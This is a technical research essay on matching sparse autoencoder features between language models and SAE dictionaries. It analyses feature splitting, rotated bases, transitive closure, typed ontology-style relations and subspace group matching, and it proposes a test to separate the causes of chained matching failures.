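Two studies compared matching rules for SAEs trained on different language models. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched several pairs of models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

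Both first pair single features by activation correlation. They then list the decoder directions of the paired features in the same order and measure how similar the two lists are as whole spaces, using two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA keeps the main directions of each space and measures how strongly linear combinations of them correlate. RSA calculates the distances between features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating one space changes neither score, so both scores can compare models whose activations have no common coordinates.

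Lan and colleagues gave each feature in one model its best partner in the other. They discarded pairs that fired mostly on punctuation, spaces and the like, and then removed the many-to-one pairs. The numbers of pairs before and after that last step varied a lot:

| Layers compared | Pairs before | Pairs after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m layer 1, Pythia-160m layer 1 | 23,600 | 7,553 | 32% |
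| Pythia-70m layer 2, Pythia-160m layer 3 | 7,788 | 3,152 | 40% |
| Pythia-70m layer 3, Pythia-160m layer 5 | 8,170 | 4,796 | 59% |
| Gemma 1 layer 12, Gemma 2 layer 14 | 4,214 | 3,553 | 84% |

In these examples, a chain that accepts only one-to-one pairs would lose between 16% and 68% of its links at a single step. Both dictionaries in each comparison had the same size (32,768 features for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma), so the loss isn't due to one dictionary having fewer features than the other. The study did not test for splitting, and the counts don't measure it. The usual minimum correlation was only 0.1, so many features could share a partner because none of them had a good match.

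The sample was also small, at 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. There were about as many features as tokens, so some features probably fired only a few times, which makes accidental matches more likely. However, a rerun on 90,000 tokens gave similar whole-space scores for the Pythia models.

Removing the many-to-one pairs raised most scores slightly and lowered a few. The largest reported change was between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, where SVCCA rose from 0.03 to 0.35. The researchers treat the low score as an anomaly, perhaps due to matching errors, so this increase does not represent the usual effect well.

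Son and colleagues built their one-to-one matching differently, by repeatedly pairing the two most correlated features that were both still unmatched. They compared this with matching every feature to its best partner, even if that partner was already matched to another feature.

| Gemma 2, two billion and nine billion parameters | Many-to-one | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| Highest SVCCA (layers 14 and 19) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
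| SVCCA in the middle layers | 0.54–0.66 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Highest RSA | about 0.20 | 0.22 |

Random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034 on SVCCA, so the similarity was far above chance under either rule. The choice of rule made a modest difference.

Many-to-one pairs would lower the scores even if they were correct, so the higher one-to-one scores don't show that those pairs are wrong. Suppose a letter feature and a digit feature in one model both match a single base64 feature in the other. The letter and digit features are some distance apart, but the base64 feature is at distance zero from itself, and this mismatch lowers the RSA score. Lan and colleagues similarly describe the problem as a larger region of one space collapsing to a point in the other.

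In the Gemma 2 study, the greedy rule assigns a feature a worse partner when its best one is already taken. Before any filtering, the rule therefore can't raise the average correlation of the same features' matches. The whole-space score rose anyway, so a better score for the space doesn't mean that individual features are better matched.

The layers that match best by correlation also differ from those that match best by SVCCA. After filtering, the average correlation between paired features in the two Gemma 2 models peaked at 0.74, for layer 22 of the smaller and layer 39 of the larger. But layer 39 had an average SVCCA of 0.374, well below the middle layers. In the other study, some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA of about 0.03. Individual features can thus match well even when the spaces they belong to are arranged differently overall, and a similar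 arrangement doesn't confirm any particular match. Carrying a label along a chain requires the individual matches to be right.

The comparison can also be limited to features for one topic. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 one-to-one pairs for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, and 228 pairs for time had 0.59. Shuffling the partners gave 0.15 and 0.05, so the smaller group also had a higher chance score, as Gröger and colleagues' analysis of width and sample size would suggest. For these groups, one-to-one pairs scored much higher than many-to-one pairs, perhaps because a few repeated partners matter more in a small set.

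The direction of matching also affects the score. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories. Before filtering, SVCCA was 0.73 when several features of the first SAE could share a partner in the second, and 0.80 when several features of the second could share a partner in the first. When they matched features by cosine similarity instead of activation correlation, every feature had its own partner. At least in this small model, the many-to-one matches came from the choice of measure, not because the two dictionaries had to divide concepts differently.

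The researchers also varied dictionary size, both within Pythia-70m and between the two Pythia models, and saw no clear trend in the scores. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The comparisons within Pythia-70m kept less than 4% of feature pairs after filtering, and the SAEs had trained on 100 million tokens, about 1% as many as the public SAEs in the main experiments. With so few pairs left, a broad feature that had split could easily have been filtered out before the researchers computed the scores.

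## How much of the failure comes from splitting

No published study seems to have chained SAE matches through three or more dictionaries, counted how often the chained matches disagree with direct ones, and sorted the disagreements by cause. Worked examples can show that splitting breaks a chain, but not how often. The closest evidence is a comparison of composed and direct matches across layers, and several 2026 studies of SAEs that differ only in random seed.

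Balagansky and colleagues compared matches across layers in Gemma 2 and found that composed matches got worse with distance, while direct matches held up better. They followed 100 features over 16 layers and averaged a language model's grades, which were 1 for different descriptions, 2 for possibly similar ones and 3 for the same. This average can't show how much of the decline came from splitting. It would probably be about 2 if every chain ended at a sibling of the right feature, but it would also be 2 if half of the chains ended at the right feature and the other half at unrelated ones.

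The features also drift from layer to layer, and the average number of active features per token ranged from 70 to 116 across the SAEs for the layers in question. All of these SAEs had about 16,000 features and every match was one-to-one, so the study doesn't vary dictionary size or include many-to-one links. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one.

### SAEs of equal size

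When two SAEs have the same size and training data, there is no general reason for one to split concepts more finely than the other. One could still have three base64 features where the other has one, and the reverse could be true for another concept. If this were common, several features in one SAE would often have the same best match in the other.

In the 96 GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, which have 16,384 features each, only roughly 2% of the features with a best partner above a cosine of 0.7 lose their match when features can't share a partner. This estimate comes from the overlap of 0.978 between the features matched by best partner and those matched by one-to-one assignment. Any feature that assignment matches above 0.7 must also have a best partner above 0.7, so the features matched by assignment are a subset of those matched by best partner.

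Peng and colleagues got a similar result for SAEs trained on different collections of text. They first matched dictionaries of 16,384 features one to one, then applied a stricter rule that kept a match only if neither feature had any other candidate above 0.7. The matched share barely fell, from 26–59% to 25–57% depending on the pair of collections.

Both counts miss splits whose children point far from the parent. A child like the "ab" feature, with a cosine of about 0.4 to its parent, would go unmatched.

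There is also less failure to explain than the average match rate suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each feature's chance $p$ of having a match in another seed's SAE. The mean was about 0.75, but the chances were very uneven: 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% had one in at most 5%. This matters for chains. Among features of A that have a direct match in C, the share with no match in B, where the chain stops at once, is

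$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[p]}.$$

If every feature had the same 0.75 chance, this would be 25%. With the measured shares at the two extremes, it is at most about 15%, because a feature that has a match in one SAE usually has one in the others too. The calculation assumes independent seeds and covers only the first link.

Li tested for splitting more directly by letting several features substitute for one in the removal test. In each of three settings, Li sampled 640 features from five SAEs and paired each with its one-to-one match in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs.

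For every pair, Li also built two replacements from several features. One is a sum of up to eight features from the second SAE, chosen one at a time to bring the sum as close as possible to the original feature's contribution at that layer. The other is a weighted mix of all the features in the second SAE, fitted by ridge regression. Li built both on one set of images and scored them on another. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs passed.

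| Vision model, layer and dictionary size | Single match | Up to eight features | Fitted mix of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

To see how small these gains are, suppose that every failure came from a clean split into three equally active children. Removing one child wouldn't reproduce the effect of removing the parent, but removing all three would. In the other direction, nothing in the coarser SAE could stand in for a single child. Since Li tested each pair of SAEs in both directions, about one failure in four would be a parent matched to a single child, and matching it to the group instead would make it pass. In the last setting, where 770 pairs failed, that would mean about 190 extra passes. The actual gain was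 5. This is a net figure, so pairs that passed only with the single match could hide a few more new passes, but not enough to explain the difference.

The fitted mix gained 62 passes in the same setting. It can use all 3,072 features, so those passes may not involve splits. It also helped few weak matches, which Li defined as those where the cosine between the two features' decoder directions or between their encoder directions was 0.7 or less. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 weak matches, and at most 11 of them passed with the mix.

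As in GPT-2, passes were concentrated in particular features. In the last setting, 70% of pairs passed. If passes were independent, about 24% of features would pass into all four other SAEs, but 368 of the 640 (57.5%) did.

In a third study, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of 8,192 features on Pythia-70m with three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. The activations of stable features correlated strongly with those of their best match (median 0.90) but hardly at all with those of their second-best match (0.03 at most).

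These numbers are hard to reconcile with frequent splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in a clean split, the activation similarity between a child and its parent is the square root of the child's share of the parent's activity, measured as mean squared activation. Two equal children would each score about 0.71. A score of 0.90 means the partner covers 81% of the feature's activity. If a single other feature covered the remaining 19%, it would score about 0.44, far above 0.03.

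This argument has two gaps. The second-best match is the feature second closest in direction, which may not be the one that accounts for the rest of the activity. Also, Lim and colleagues checked only stable features, which are less likely to have split because each has a close partner in both other SAEs.

A feature from one seed can look like the parent of a feature from another. Suvorikova and colleagues compared 64-feature SAEs, trained on a small language model of children's stories, with a method that divides each feature's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE. In one pair, both features responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first feature's activity to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's activity. The rest went to other features, as expected if the second feature is a parent with more than one child. This one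 example doesn't show how common such pairs are.

At equal size, splitting into a few features is probably a minor cause of failed matches. None of these studies composed matches, so applying this conclusion to chains is an inference from single matches.

### Rotated bases and other rival causes

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same space. In each of their SAEs, the decoder directions of the unstable features (those with a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs) filled 59–65% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with 80–81% for stable features. The unstable features also filled much the same space from seed to seed, even though their individual directions differed. This is possible because two SAEs can cover the same plane with different pairs of directions.

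Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy model with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

Rotated bases can break a chain of matches without any splitting. For example, dictionary A might have two features in a plane, at 0 and 90 degrees, while B has the same pair rotated by 30 degrees and C has it rotated by 60. A cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7 allows angles up to about 45 degrees, so A's feature at 0 degrees matches B's at 30, and B's matches C's at 60, but A's feature doesn't match C's because they are 60 degrees apart.

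| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 30° | 60° |
| Second | 90° | 120° | 150° |

The chain pairs A's first feature with C's first, and A's second with C's second. The features in each pair are 60 degrees apart, so neither pair is a direct match. The only direct match is between A's second feature and C's first, which are 30 degrees apart. The chain therefore produces two extra pairs and misses the direct match, even though every dictionary has two features for the same plane.

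Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Lim and colleagues argue against a related idea, that a match above 0.7 may just be whichever direction in a shared subspace happens to lie nearby. They found that matched features fired on the same tokens, which they shouldn't do if the matches were accidental. The correlation was highest (0.95) for the tenth of features with the closest neighbours in their own dictionary, where an accidental match would be easiest, and lowest (0.87) for the most isolated tenth. Both accounts can be right, because this result is about features that have matches and the rotated-basis account is mainly about features that don't.

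A special case affects the features people are most likely to study. In many language models, a few huge activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that an SAE can rebuild this direction with one aligned feature, or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. The TopK objective does not favor either solution, and each seed learns a different set of features.

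Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each feature from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another seed's SAE, compared with about 27 of a random 50. One-to-one matching changed the top-50 match rate by less than 0.3 percentage points, so shared partners weren't the reason so few matched. A penalty on total activity, which favours the single aligned feature, raised the top-50 match rate from 6.4% to 94.9%.

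When several features stand in for one direction, they have to be active together for their other components to cancel, unlike the children of a split, which cover separate cases. These features make up only about 1% of a dictionary. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match in the affected models. The match rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%, so most failures have some other cause.

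Training choices can also change match rates a great deal. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million activation vectors to 29% with 50 million. But Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion vectors and still found that about 8% of features were unstable.

The number of features active per token also affects stability. Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, but only 3.4% with 256. Many features never fired in the 256 setting, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. A study that changes dictionary size and any of these settings together can't attribute the difference to splitting.

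### What is known about unequal sizes

Match rates depend on dictionary size even when both dictionaries are the same size. On layer 11 of DINOv2, 1,038 of Li's 2,560 pairs passed when each SAE had 6,144 features, and 1,790 passed when each had 3,072. A difference in size between the dictionaries has a further effect, and splitting should matter most in that case.

Peng and colleagues come closest to measuring how much of the failure comes from splitting. In their 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary, 72.6% of features had a match in every larger dictionary, compared with 87% when only the seed changed. The gap of about 14 percentage points is a rough measure of how much matching to larger dictionaries lowers the match rate. It could understate splitting, because a feature that splits can still count as matched and a larger dictionary has more features that could match by chance.

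These comparisons also start from the small dictionary. Starting from the large one, most features can't have a partner of their own, because the small dictionary's 4,096 features are only 3% of the large one's 131,072. Chains that go from large to small and back to large are the most likely to end at the wrong sibling, and they remain untested.

Researchers can detect splits with certainty in synthetic data because they know the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports splitting only with a dictionary of 512 features, twice the number of true features, and in only 5 of 20 runs at that size. But the SAEs individually recovered less than 4% of the true features on average in every setting, so these results are a poor guide to SAEs that find most of their concepts.

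### A test that would separate the causes

A suitable test needs SAEs of two sizes, say 4,096 and 16,384 features, trained on the same layer of one model with several seeds at each size. The test keeps the two end dictionaries fixed and changes only the middle one. The direct matches between the end dictionaries then stay the same, so any change in the number of failures must come from the middle dictionary.

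This gives four kinds of triple. Triples of three small or three large dictionaries show how many chains fail when size stays the same, whether from drift past the cutoff, rotated bases or too little training. In a small-large-small triple, any extra errors should come mostly from combined features rather than clean splits. In a large-small-large triple, splits should lead chains to the wrong sibling, and chains should end where the small dictionary lacks the concept.

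The procedure for each triple would be as follows:

1. Match each dictionary to the next, and the first directly to the last, by best partner with a cutoff of 0.7. Keep the features of the first dictionary that have a direct match in the last. Each chain now ends at the same partner as the direct match, ends at a different one, or stops in the middle.
2. Make a list of siblings, using different text and without looking at the chains. Two features are siblings if each fires almost only where a common parent fires, they rarely fire together, and the parent's children jointly cover most of its cases. The parents come from a separate small SAE that isn't part of any triple.
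3. Score the chains again, and count a chain as correct if it ends at a sibling of the direct partner.
4. Shuffle the partners in the second link and repeat both scorings. This shows how many failures the sibling rule forgives by chance.

Chains that fail at first but succeed on the second scoring, beyond what the shuffled control would predict, failed because of splitting.

The rule based on firing separates splitting from rotated bases, because features at right angles in a plane often fire together. Treating any features linked to the same middle feature as siblings would be simpler, but every wrong turn at the middle feature would then disappear on rescoring, whatever its cause. Following links to define groups would also hide the errors from rotated bases, since the links in the example above join all six features. Lists of parents and children are practical to make at this scale. Peng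 and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent-child pairs from a single dictionary, based on which features were active together.

The counts below are invented and only show how to read the results. Each row starts from 1,000 features that have a direct match.

| Triple (invented counts) | Wrong partner | Wrong partner after rescoring | Chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-small-small | 10 | 9 | 110 |
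| Small-large-small | 40 | 35 | 90 |
| Large-large-large | 20 | 15 | 230 |
| Large-small-large | 420 | 90 | 380 |
| Large-small-large, shuffled | 620 | 614 | 380 |

Rescoring removes 330 of the 800 chain failures in the large-small-large triple but only 6 of 620 in the shuffled control, so chance explains very little of the improvement. Splitting would therefore account for about 41% of the failures. Of the 470 left, roughly 245 would probably occur even with a large middle dictionary, since that many remain in the large-large-large triple. The other 225 come from the smaller middle dictionary but don't involve a wrong sibling. In the small-large-small triple, the larger middle dictionary adds 30 wrong partners, and rescoring removes few of them, which would point to combined features.

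The figure of 330 would be a lower bound because it would miss cases where a child feature's direction is too far from its parent's. In those cases, the chain stops instead of reaching a sibling, and rescoring can't repair it. Checking whether some feature in the middle dictionary fires on nearly all of the starting feature's inputs would help distinguish these cases from missing concepts.

Comparing the test's results under decoder cosine and activation correlation would also help to expose absorption, because gaps in a parent feature's firing should break more chains under activation correlation.

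Too low a limit on the number of active features can also cause splitting by itself. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether failures come from the limit or from the difference in size. It would also help to vary the order of the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both kept it the same for every seed, which probably makes features easier to match.

Five seeds at each size would give 50 large-small-large triples, but these are not independent because they share dictionaries. Li's error ranges come from resampling features while keeping the SAEs fixed, so they leave out the variation between training runs. That variation can be the larger source of uncertainty. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared two topics using five SAEs, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents. The test should therefore resample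 whole SAEs.

Some of the necessary dictionaries already exist. The 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues form 142,880 triples in which all three SAEs are the same size. For the Gemini model, Peng and colleagues have two seeds each at 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features. That is enough to try both mixed orders, but they would need a third seed at each size for the equal-size triples.

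## Composing matches between groups of features

When a base64 feature splits into three in a larger dictionary, it may have no single correct match there, but the three features together still correspond to it. Matching groups of features can preserve this correspondence. It is less clear how to combine a group match between dictionaries A and B with one between B and C to match A to C, because the two matches may group B's features differently.

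### Transitive closure

The simplest method puts two features in the same group whenever a path of matches connects them. This is the transitive closure of the matches, and it is transitive by definition, since a path from a to b and a path from b to c form a path from a to c. SAE stitching forms its groups this way. The result is sensible for a clean split, because it groups a parent with its children and nothing else.

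The drawback is that one wrong link fuses two groups. Suppose two groups have ten features each, so they contain 90 correct pairs. A single false link between them adds 100 wrong pairs, more than half of the total. The damage also grows abruptly. If 10,000 equal groups receive 4,000 false links at random, nearly all the fused groups stay small. With 10,000 false links, about 80% of the groups fuse into one. The change comes at 5,000 links, when each group has one false link on average. (This is a standard result about random networks, not a measurement on features.)

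The same problem affects entity matching, the task of finding records in different databases that describe the same company or product. In *TransClean*, De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge pairs of company records. On the pairs it judged directly, it had a precision of 86% and an F1 score of 81.54 out of 100. When they also counted the pairs implied by transitive closure, precision fell to 0.02% and F1 to 0.04. The precision of CLER, a stronger matcher, fell only from 98% to 87%, and its F1 score rose slightly because some of the implied pairs were correct matches it had missed.

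TransClean uses the implied pairs to find false links. CLER's 213,000 matches implied another 69,000, and CLER rejected 48,500 of these when run on them directly. If a and c are different companies, at least one link on any path between them must be false. TransClean therefore selects the links on short paths between the two members of each rejected pair, along with the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group. A person or a language model checks these links, and the matcher trains on the answers. After several rounds, TransClean restores a removed link if the matcher accepts every pair that the link would imply.

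To test the method, De Meer Pardo and Braschler used the dataset's known matches to answer 10,000 checks. The method removed 78% of CLER's false matches and 2% of its true ones. For DistilBERT, it removed 96% of the false matches but also 36% of the true ones. The average gain in F1 was 24.42 points, though most of that came from two cases where F1 started near zero. In the other five cases, the gain was between 0 and about 6 points.

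The check would take little compute for features, since the direct comparison is only a cosine or a correlation. But it assumes a transitive relation like "the same company", and feature matches aren't always transitive. Letters and digits both link correctly to the base64 parent, yet they don't match each other. With directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, both neighboring pairs are above the cutoff, but the directions at 0 and 90 degrees don't match. In both cases, the rejected pair would start a search for a false link, and the procedure could remove a correct one. To avoid this, a match has to record how the two features are related.

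### Typed relations

W3C's *SKOS Simple Knowledge Organization System Reference* (2009), a standard for linking thesauri and classification schemes, makes a similar distinction. Its closeMatch relation links concepts that are interchangeable in some searches, and its exactMatch relation links concepts that are interchangeable in a wide range of them. W3C made exactMatch transitive but not closeMatch, so that small errors wouldn't compound across several schemes. Two features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 are a closeMatch in this sense.

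Using the SKOS relation exactMatch too freely causes contradictions. In an example Sun gave on a W3C mailing list, two concepts, one broader than the other, are both exact matches of the same concept in another scheme. By transitivity they are then exact matches of each other, which contradicts the hierarchy. The same problem arises when a parent feature and its child have the same best match. SKOS also has relations for broader and narrower matches, but no rule for combining them with exactMatch. Alexiev called the lack of such a rule unfortunate in an exchange with Isaac (2013).

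*Algebras of ontology alignment relations* (Euzenat, 2008) gives a full set of rules for ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of classes. The rules carry over to features if we treat each feature as the set of inputs on which it fires. Exactly one of five relations then holds between any two features a and b: a is equal to b, broader than b (it fires on all of b's inputs and more), narrower than b, overlapping with b (each also fires without the other), or disjoint from b. The table shows which relations between a and c remain possible once we know how a relates to b and how b relates to c.

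| a to b | b equal to c | b broader than c | b narrower than c | b overlapping with c | b disjoint from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | equal | broader | narrower | overlapping | disjoint |
| Broader | broader | broader | any except disjoint | broader or overlapping | broader, overlapping or disjoint |
| Narrower | narrower | any | narrower | narrower, overlapping or disjoint | disjoint |
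| Overlapping | overlapping | broader, overlapping or disjoint | narrower or overlapping | any | broader, overlapping or disjoint |
| Disjoint | disjoint | disjoint | narrower, overlapping or disjoint | narrower, overlapping or disjoint | any |

The same rules appear in spatial reasoning as RCC5, the five-relation version of the region connection calculus. *A Complete Classification of Tractability in RCC-5* defines a region as any non-empty subset of a fixed set, and the set of inputs on which a feature fires fits this definition. *The Complexity of Reasoning about Spatial Congruence* (2011) explains that a finer version, RCC8, distinguishes a region's boundary from its interior. Sets of inputs have no boundary, so the extra relations have no use here.

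For the base64 chains, the rules give correct but often weak results. A chain from letters in one large dictionary, through the parent, to digits in another is "narrower, then broader", which allows any relation. So the chain no longer implies that letters match digits, but it doesn't identify the right child either. A chain from the parent in one small dictionary, through letters, to the parent in another is "broader, then narrower", which rules out only the disjoint relation. The chain from "blue" to "square" through "blue square" gives the same result, and the true relation there is overlapping.

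The two base64 parents are equal, but the rules can't establish this even when the chain uses all three children. Chaining through each child gives the same result, "any except disjoint". The missing fact is that the children jointly cover both parents, which a group match can express but a relation between two features can't.

Several weak answers can still combine into a stronger one. If one middle dictionary leaves "narrower, overlapping or disjoint" and another leaves "any except disjoint", only narrower and overlapping remain. If no relation remains, at least one of the recorded links is wrong. This provides a check like TransClean's without treating every pair of siblings as an error. Inants and Euzenat's *An Algebra of Qualitative Taxonomical Relations for Ontology Alignments* describes how to apply this check to a whole network by intersecting the direct relations with the composed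 ones for every three ontologies, and repeating until nothing changes.

They also warn that the five-relation rules are sound only if no class is empty. In an SAE, the empty classes are dead features, which never fire. A dead feature is trivially both narrower than every live feature and disjoint from it, so it would produce false contradictions. Dead features should therefore be removed before any matches are composed.

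### Containment on imperfect data

Real features rarely fit inside each other exactly, so a researcher might call feature a narrower than feature b when b fires in at least 90% of the cases where a does. Under this definition, a can be narrower than b, and b narrower than c, without a being narrower than c.

To see how much it does guarantee, let $x$ be the share of a's firings that fall in b, $y$ the share of b's firings that fall in c, and $r$ the number of times more often b fires than a. If a fires on $N$ inputs, $xN$ of them are also in b. Feature b fires on $rN$ inputs, of which $(1-y)rN$ are outside c. In the worst case, all of those are inputs on which a fires too. Subtracting them and dividing by $N$ gives

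$$\text{share of a in c} \;\ge\; x - r(1-y).$$

If both shares are 90% and b is five times as common as a, the bound is $0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, so only 40% of a's firings are sure to fall in c. *Algebraic calculi for weighted ontology alignments* (Inants, Atencia and Euzenat) states the same bound in a different form. The figures below follow from the formula.

| How many times as common b is as a | Guaranteed share, both links at 90% | Guaranteed share, both links at 99% |
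|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 70% | 97% |
| 5 | 40% | 94% |
| 9 | 0% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 49% |

The size ratio matters because the small share of a common feature's firings that fall outside its match can include every firing of a rare feature. If b's exceptions were independent of a, at least 81% of a's firings would fall in c in the 90% case, whatever the ratio. But absorption can concentrate b's exceptions on a's firings. Suppose b is a complete "starts with S" feature that fires on 100 equally common words, and c is a version of it that has lost only "short". Then 99% of b's firings fall in c, but a "short" feature in another dictionary falls entirely within b and has no firings in c. The bound is $1 - 100 \times 0.01 = 0$, and this chain reaches it.

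Near-equality is safer to compose. If the two features in the first link each share at least a fraction $x$ of their firings with the other, and those in the second link at least a fraction $y$, then the two end features each share at least $x+y-1$ of their firings with the other. Two links at 0.9 guarantee 0.8, and five guarantee 0.5. The size ratio drops out of the bound because two nearly equal sets can't differ much in size. For features that are simply on or off and equally common, this bound is also stronger than the cosine bound. Two links at 0.7 guarantee 0.4, compared with −0.02 from the cosine bound.

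Storing both shares and each feature's frequency is therefore better than storing only a label such as "narrower", because these values let anyone following the chain work out when its guarantee no longer holds.

### The smallest matching groups

Typed relations still connect one feature to one feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, match whole groups of neurons between two networks. They describe each neuron by its activation vector, which lists its outputs over a fixed set of inputs. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other when their activation vectors span the same space:

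$$\operatorname{span}(z_X) = \operatorname{span}(z_Y).$$

Every neuron in X is then a weighted sum of neurons in Y, and vice versa. The next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can get the same information from either group. For an approximate match, each neuron's vector has to be within $\varepsilon$ times its own length of the space spanned by the other group.

The union of two matches is always another match, so large matches are easy to build and give little detail. Wang and colleagues therefore define a simple match as a non-empty match that is not a union of smaller ones. They prove that every match is a union of simple matches (the decomposition theorem). This follows because a match that isn't simple is a union of smaller matches, which can be broken down in the same way until only simple ones remain.

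The decomposition in the theorem isn't necessarily unique, because a match can be a union of simple matches in more than one way. One simple match can also contain another, and one of the paper's examples of this has the same form as absorption. Suppose one side has the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the other has $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. If we read these as decoder directions, the first side has clean features for "starts with S" and "short", while the "short" feature on the other side has absorbed the S direction. The two S features match on their own, but the two "short" features match only as part of the full groups of two.

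A clean split, however, doesn't count as a match under this definition. The base64 parent's activity may be the sum of its three children's, in which case the children can reconstruct the parent, but the parent can't reconstruct each child. When the activation vectors on each side are linearly independent, an exact match always has the same number of neurons on both sides. Subspace matching is better suited to rotated bases, and so to the subspaces that reappear across SAE seeds while the individual features change.

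Exact group matches compose if both links use the same middle group, because equality of spaces is transitive. Often the links use different groups, such as when A matches $\{b_1, b_2\}$ and C matches $\{b_2, b_3\}$. We then have to enlarge both groups by adding further matches until they are the same. The smallest middle group that works for both links may be very large, as can happen with transitive closure.

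Composing can also lose detail. Suppose A has directions at 0 and 90 degrees, B at 45 and 135, and C at 0 and 90. Each link matches two features with two, so the chain matches A's pair to C's pair. This is correct, but comparing A and C directly would find two one-to-one matches.

Approximate matches add error at each link. If each link allows a relative error of $\varepsilon$ and the middle group has $k$ features at right angles to each other, the distance from a feature in A to the space spanned by C's features can be as much as about $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{k})$ times the feature's length. With four middle features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit rises from 0.1 for one link to 0.3 for two. The limit can be much higher if the middle features are nearly parallel.

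There can also be too many simple matches to list. When matches are exact and the vectors are linearly independent, each neuron has at most one smallest match, and an efficient algorithm finds it. But Wang and colleagues construct an approximate case in which any half of the neurons, with their partners, form a simple match. With 32 neurons on each side, this gives about 601 million simple matches. They prove that a gap between good and bad fits, together with a strong form of independence, prevents this growth. SAE decoder directions can't all be independent, because a dictionary has more features than the space has dimensions, so activation vectors measured over many inputs are a more plausible choice.

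The experiments compared image classifiers of the same design, either VGG or ResNet, that differed only in their random starting weights. Wang and colleagues computed the largest match by starting with all the neurons in a layer of each network and repeatedly deleting any that the other network's remaining neurons couldn't reconstruct. Few neurons survived in most convolutional layers, and in the deep networks the share was close to zero. The share was higher near the input and the output, but even there few of the simple matches were small.

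The test is strict, since a group fails if even one of its neurons has a part that the other group can't reproduce. Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks really differ or subspace matching is the wrong measure. The result still makes it doubtful that small groups with exactly the same span are common enough to support chains between ordinary networks. SAEs might do better, but these experiments didn't include them.

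### Dictionaries with a built-in order

Splits would be easier to handle if each dictionary kept the parent feature alongside its children and labeled which was the parent and which were the children. Two newer SAE designs provide part of this information during training.

A Matryoshka SAE, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first few thousand features have to reconstruct the input without help from the rest, then a larger set that includes them has to do the same, and so on. If $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, training minimises

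$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_{m}\|^2,$$

plus a small term that keeps features from dying. This discourages absorption. If an early "starts with S" feature stopped firing on "short", the small dictionary would lose the S direction on that word, because the later "short" feature isn't there to supply it.

In a test on a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest match to that feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had a general feature for female words that still fired on "Lily", as well as separate features for "Lily" and "Sue".

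The larger experiment used a Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionaries, from 2,048 to 65,536 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell to about a tenth of the standard rate. In the test for splitting, with 40 features active per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an average of one main feature per first letter, compared with three for a standard SAE. It reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

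The nesting shows which features come from an early, general level, but not which child belongs to which parent. Researchers usually identify the parent by looking for a feature that is active nearly every time the child is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can produce badly wrong matches. One feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated features. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the political feature looked like a child of the time feature.

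Typed relations have the same problem because they rely on the same evidence. Ignoring very weak activations might remove the second error but not the first. Cao and colleagues also train a probe to detect when the child is active, then require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to align with the probe's. In the time example, the political feature scored much lower on this test than two genuine children.

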